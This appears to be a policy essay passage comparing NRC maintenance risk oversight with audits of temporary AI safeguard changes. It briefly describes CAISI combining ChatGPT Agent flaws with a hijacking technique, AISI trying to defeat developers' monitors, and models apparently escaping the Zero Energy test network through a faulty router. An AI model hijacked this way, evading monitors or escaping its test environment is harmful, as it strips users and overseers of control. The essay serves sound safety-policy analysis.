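Inspectors examine 10 to 20 maintenance risk assessments a year at a site with one reactor, under NRC instructions that took effect in September (*Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control*, 2026). They are allotted 65 to 115 hours, or about six hours per assessment. They walk through the plant to see whether the work has opened a flood barrier or blocked a sprinkler. When a plant is using a calculated time limit, they may also check that the equipment the plant is relying on is available. They can compare the plant's results with the NRC's own risk model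 of that plant. Independent peer reviewers must also examine any upgrade to the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

The NRC found that once it had approved a programme based on a PRA, no later inspection checked whether the PRA still matched the plant. Its staff visited eight volunteer sites and found that the owners generally kept their models sufficiently up to date, but many relied on individual engineers hearing about changes informally. Some plants had excluded equipment failures from their data without sufficient justification, or had left possible failures out of the model. The new instructions recommend that inspectors look for such problems.

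AI developers have also let outsiders test their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its voluntary agreements with AISI and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. At first its experts thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The experts then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have given an attacker control of the computers the agent could reach in that session. Assessing each flaw separately would have missed this attack.

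AISI had access to Astra's full chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, for its supply-chain tests. AISI has also tried to defeat the monitors that leading developers use internally. Outsiders can therefore measure how a model behaves in a chosen test and how often a safeguard fails. Their results may differ from the developer's, as they did for Astra.

The yearly incident rate is harder to check. An auditor would need to know how many tasks the agent performs, what permission it has for each, and how many dangerous attempts the monitor catches. GovAI's proposal to give evaluators employee-like access would help, because much of this information exists only inside the company. But the auditor would still have to judge whether the developer had left out an important route to harm. AI auditors have much less to compare with than PRA reviewers, who can check a plant's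 model against an agreed engineering standard and models of similar plants. Independent auditors can also forecast badly. AISI had no commercial reason to underestimate Astra, yet its chief executive told The Guardian that it had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

The NRC approves the method in advance, then inspects a sample of equipment outages instead of reviewing every one. An AI company's auditor could do the same with routine changes, since it could not review every change that lasts less than two days. This works for a nuclear plant because its design changes slowly. The NRC expects owners to update their PRAs at least every two refuelling outages, or roughly every three to four years. After a jump in an AI system's capabilities, the auditor would have to review the method again before anyone could rely on its results, and that review might take longer than the trial.

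Another difference is that a plant's owner cannot refuse an NRC inspection, whereas an AI developer can end a voluntary testing agreement or limit what the testers see.

### Whether people use up an allowance

Staff can come to treat a limit as a target. Suppose that without a limit, the invented company's 20 yearly changes would have added an average of 2E-5 each, because staff tried to finish quickly. Once staff know that 1E-4 is acceptable, they let trials run longer, and the average rises to 5E-5. The yearly total rises from 4E-4 to 1E-3. Each change and the yearly total are still within their limits, but temporary changes now add two and a half times as much risk.

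The history of US nuclear maintenance gives some support to this worry. Plants came to do planned work, as well as repairs, under time limits meant for repairs. Owners had found a profitable use for time the rules already gave them. This does not show that individual jobs expanded to fill the limit, and some of the extra maintenance made equipment more reliable.

How regulators use a limit can change the incentive. The NRC tells inspectors that they may give low priority to a calculated time limit if its added risk is less than a tenth of the threshold for special action. This rewards plants for staying well below the threshold, but it equally rewards calculations that make the risk look small. The NRC therefore also asks inspectors to prioritize limits that use new PRA methods or changed assumptions.

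Koessler and colleagues point out that an AI company that sets its risk threshold in advance cannot easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable. But the threshold also gives the company another reason to produce a low estimate, so an outside check is most important when the estimate is just below the threshold.

The UK's ALARP principle could keep a limit from becoming a target. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1E-4 and broadly acceptable below 1E-6. Between these values, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Under such a rule, the invented company could not run a five-day trial with every customer if a two-day trial with a tenth of them would give the same information. Critics of ALARP say it is vague and can make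 organisations too cautious and discourage innovation. The company could make the rule more specific by requiring the team to write down the shortest trial that would answer its question.

The incentive also depends on the kind of change. A test with safeguards off ends naturally when the evaluators have their results, although they can always find a reason for more runs. A product team waiting for better monitoring earns revenue each day the tool stays available. After a capability jump, early use may bring a lead over competitors, which would make an unused allowance especially tempting.

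### Planning duties without the numbers

A developer could adopt the duties that come with the nuclear limits but not the probabilities. Before a change, staff would list the safeguards in force, check that they work, and rule out other changes that would weaken the same protection. They would also name someone to approve the work, write down what would make them stop, and clean up before closing the change.

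Much of the value of these duties does not depend on an accurate incident rate. Checking the network connection would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whether the chance of harm was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. In AISI's simulation, one extra sentence about scope prevented most of the attacks. The Maintenance Rule itself contains no numerical limit, and during refuelling, US plants rely largely on keeping enough equipment available for each safety function.

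The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, which all suit a system whose behaviour becomes clear only in use. Its evidence is that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before letting more employees use the model as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, under monitoring.

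The same episode supports the opposite conclusion, that such duties give false assurance. Anthropic carried out a review designed for the purpose but missed the main problem. Staff who see that a model has passed may watch it less closely. AISI built the Zero Energy network with a specialist security company, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, yet the faulty router still gave the models an easier route in. A developer with less expertise could complete a checklist and miss a similar fault.

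Duties without numbers are also harder to enforce. If a plant calculates its maintenance risk, the NRC can measure how far the plant underestimated it and grade the violation by the size of the error. For plants that use only qualitative assessments, inspectors normally have to follow a separate process with qualitative criteria. An AI regulator would often have only qualitative assessments to review, and a company could defend almost any decision by showing that somebody had considered the risk.

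The objection is strong against duties that require only a document or a meeting, but much weaker against a rule that no run may start until someone has tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the test environment. An inspector can repeat that test, and its result does not depend on how carefully anyone filled in a form. When developers switch off safeguards or make modest updates, duties of this kind address failures that have already happened, and developers lose little by adopting them.

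These limits do not settle whether a much more capable model should run at all. Even if the hypothetical company verified every safeguard, limited the trial to two days and cleaned up afterwards, it could still have given its agent a level of access to customers' databases that no available monitor could make safe.
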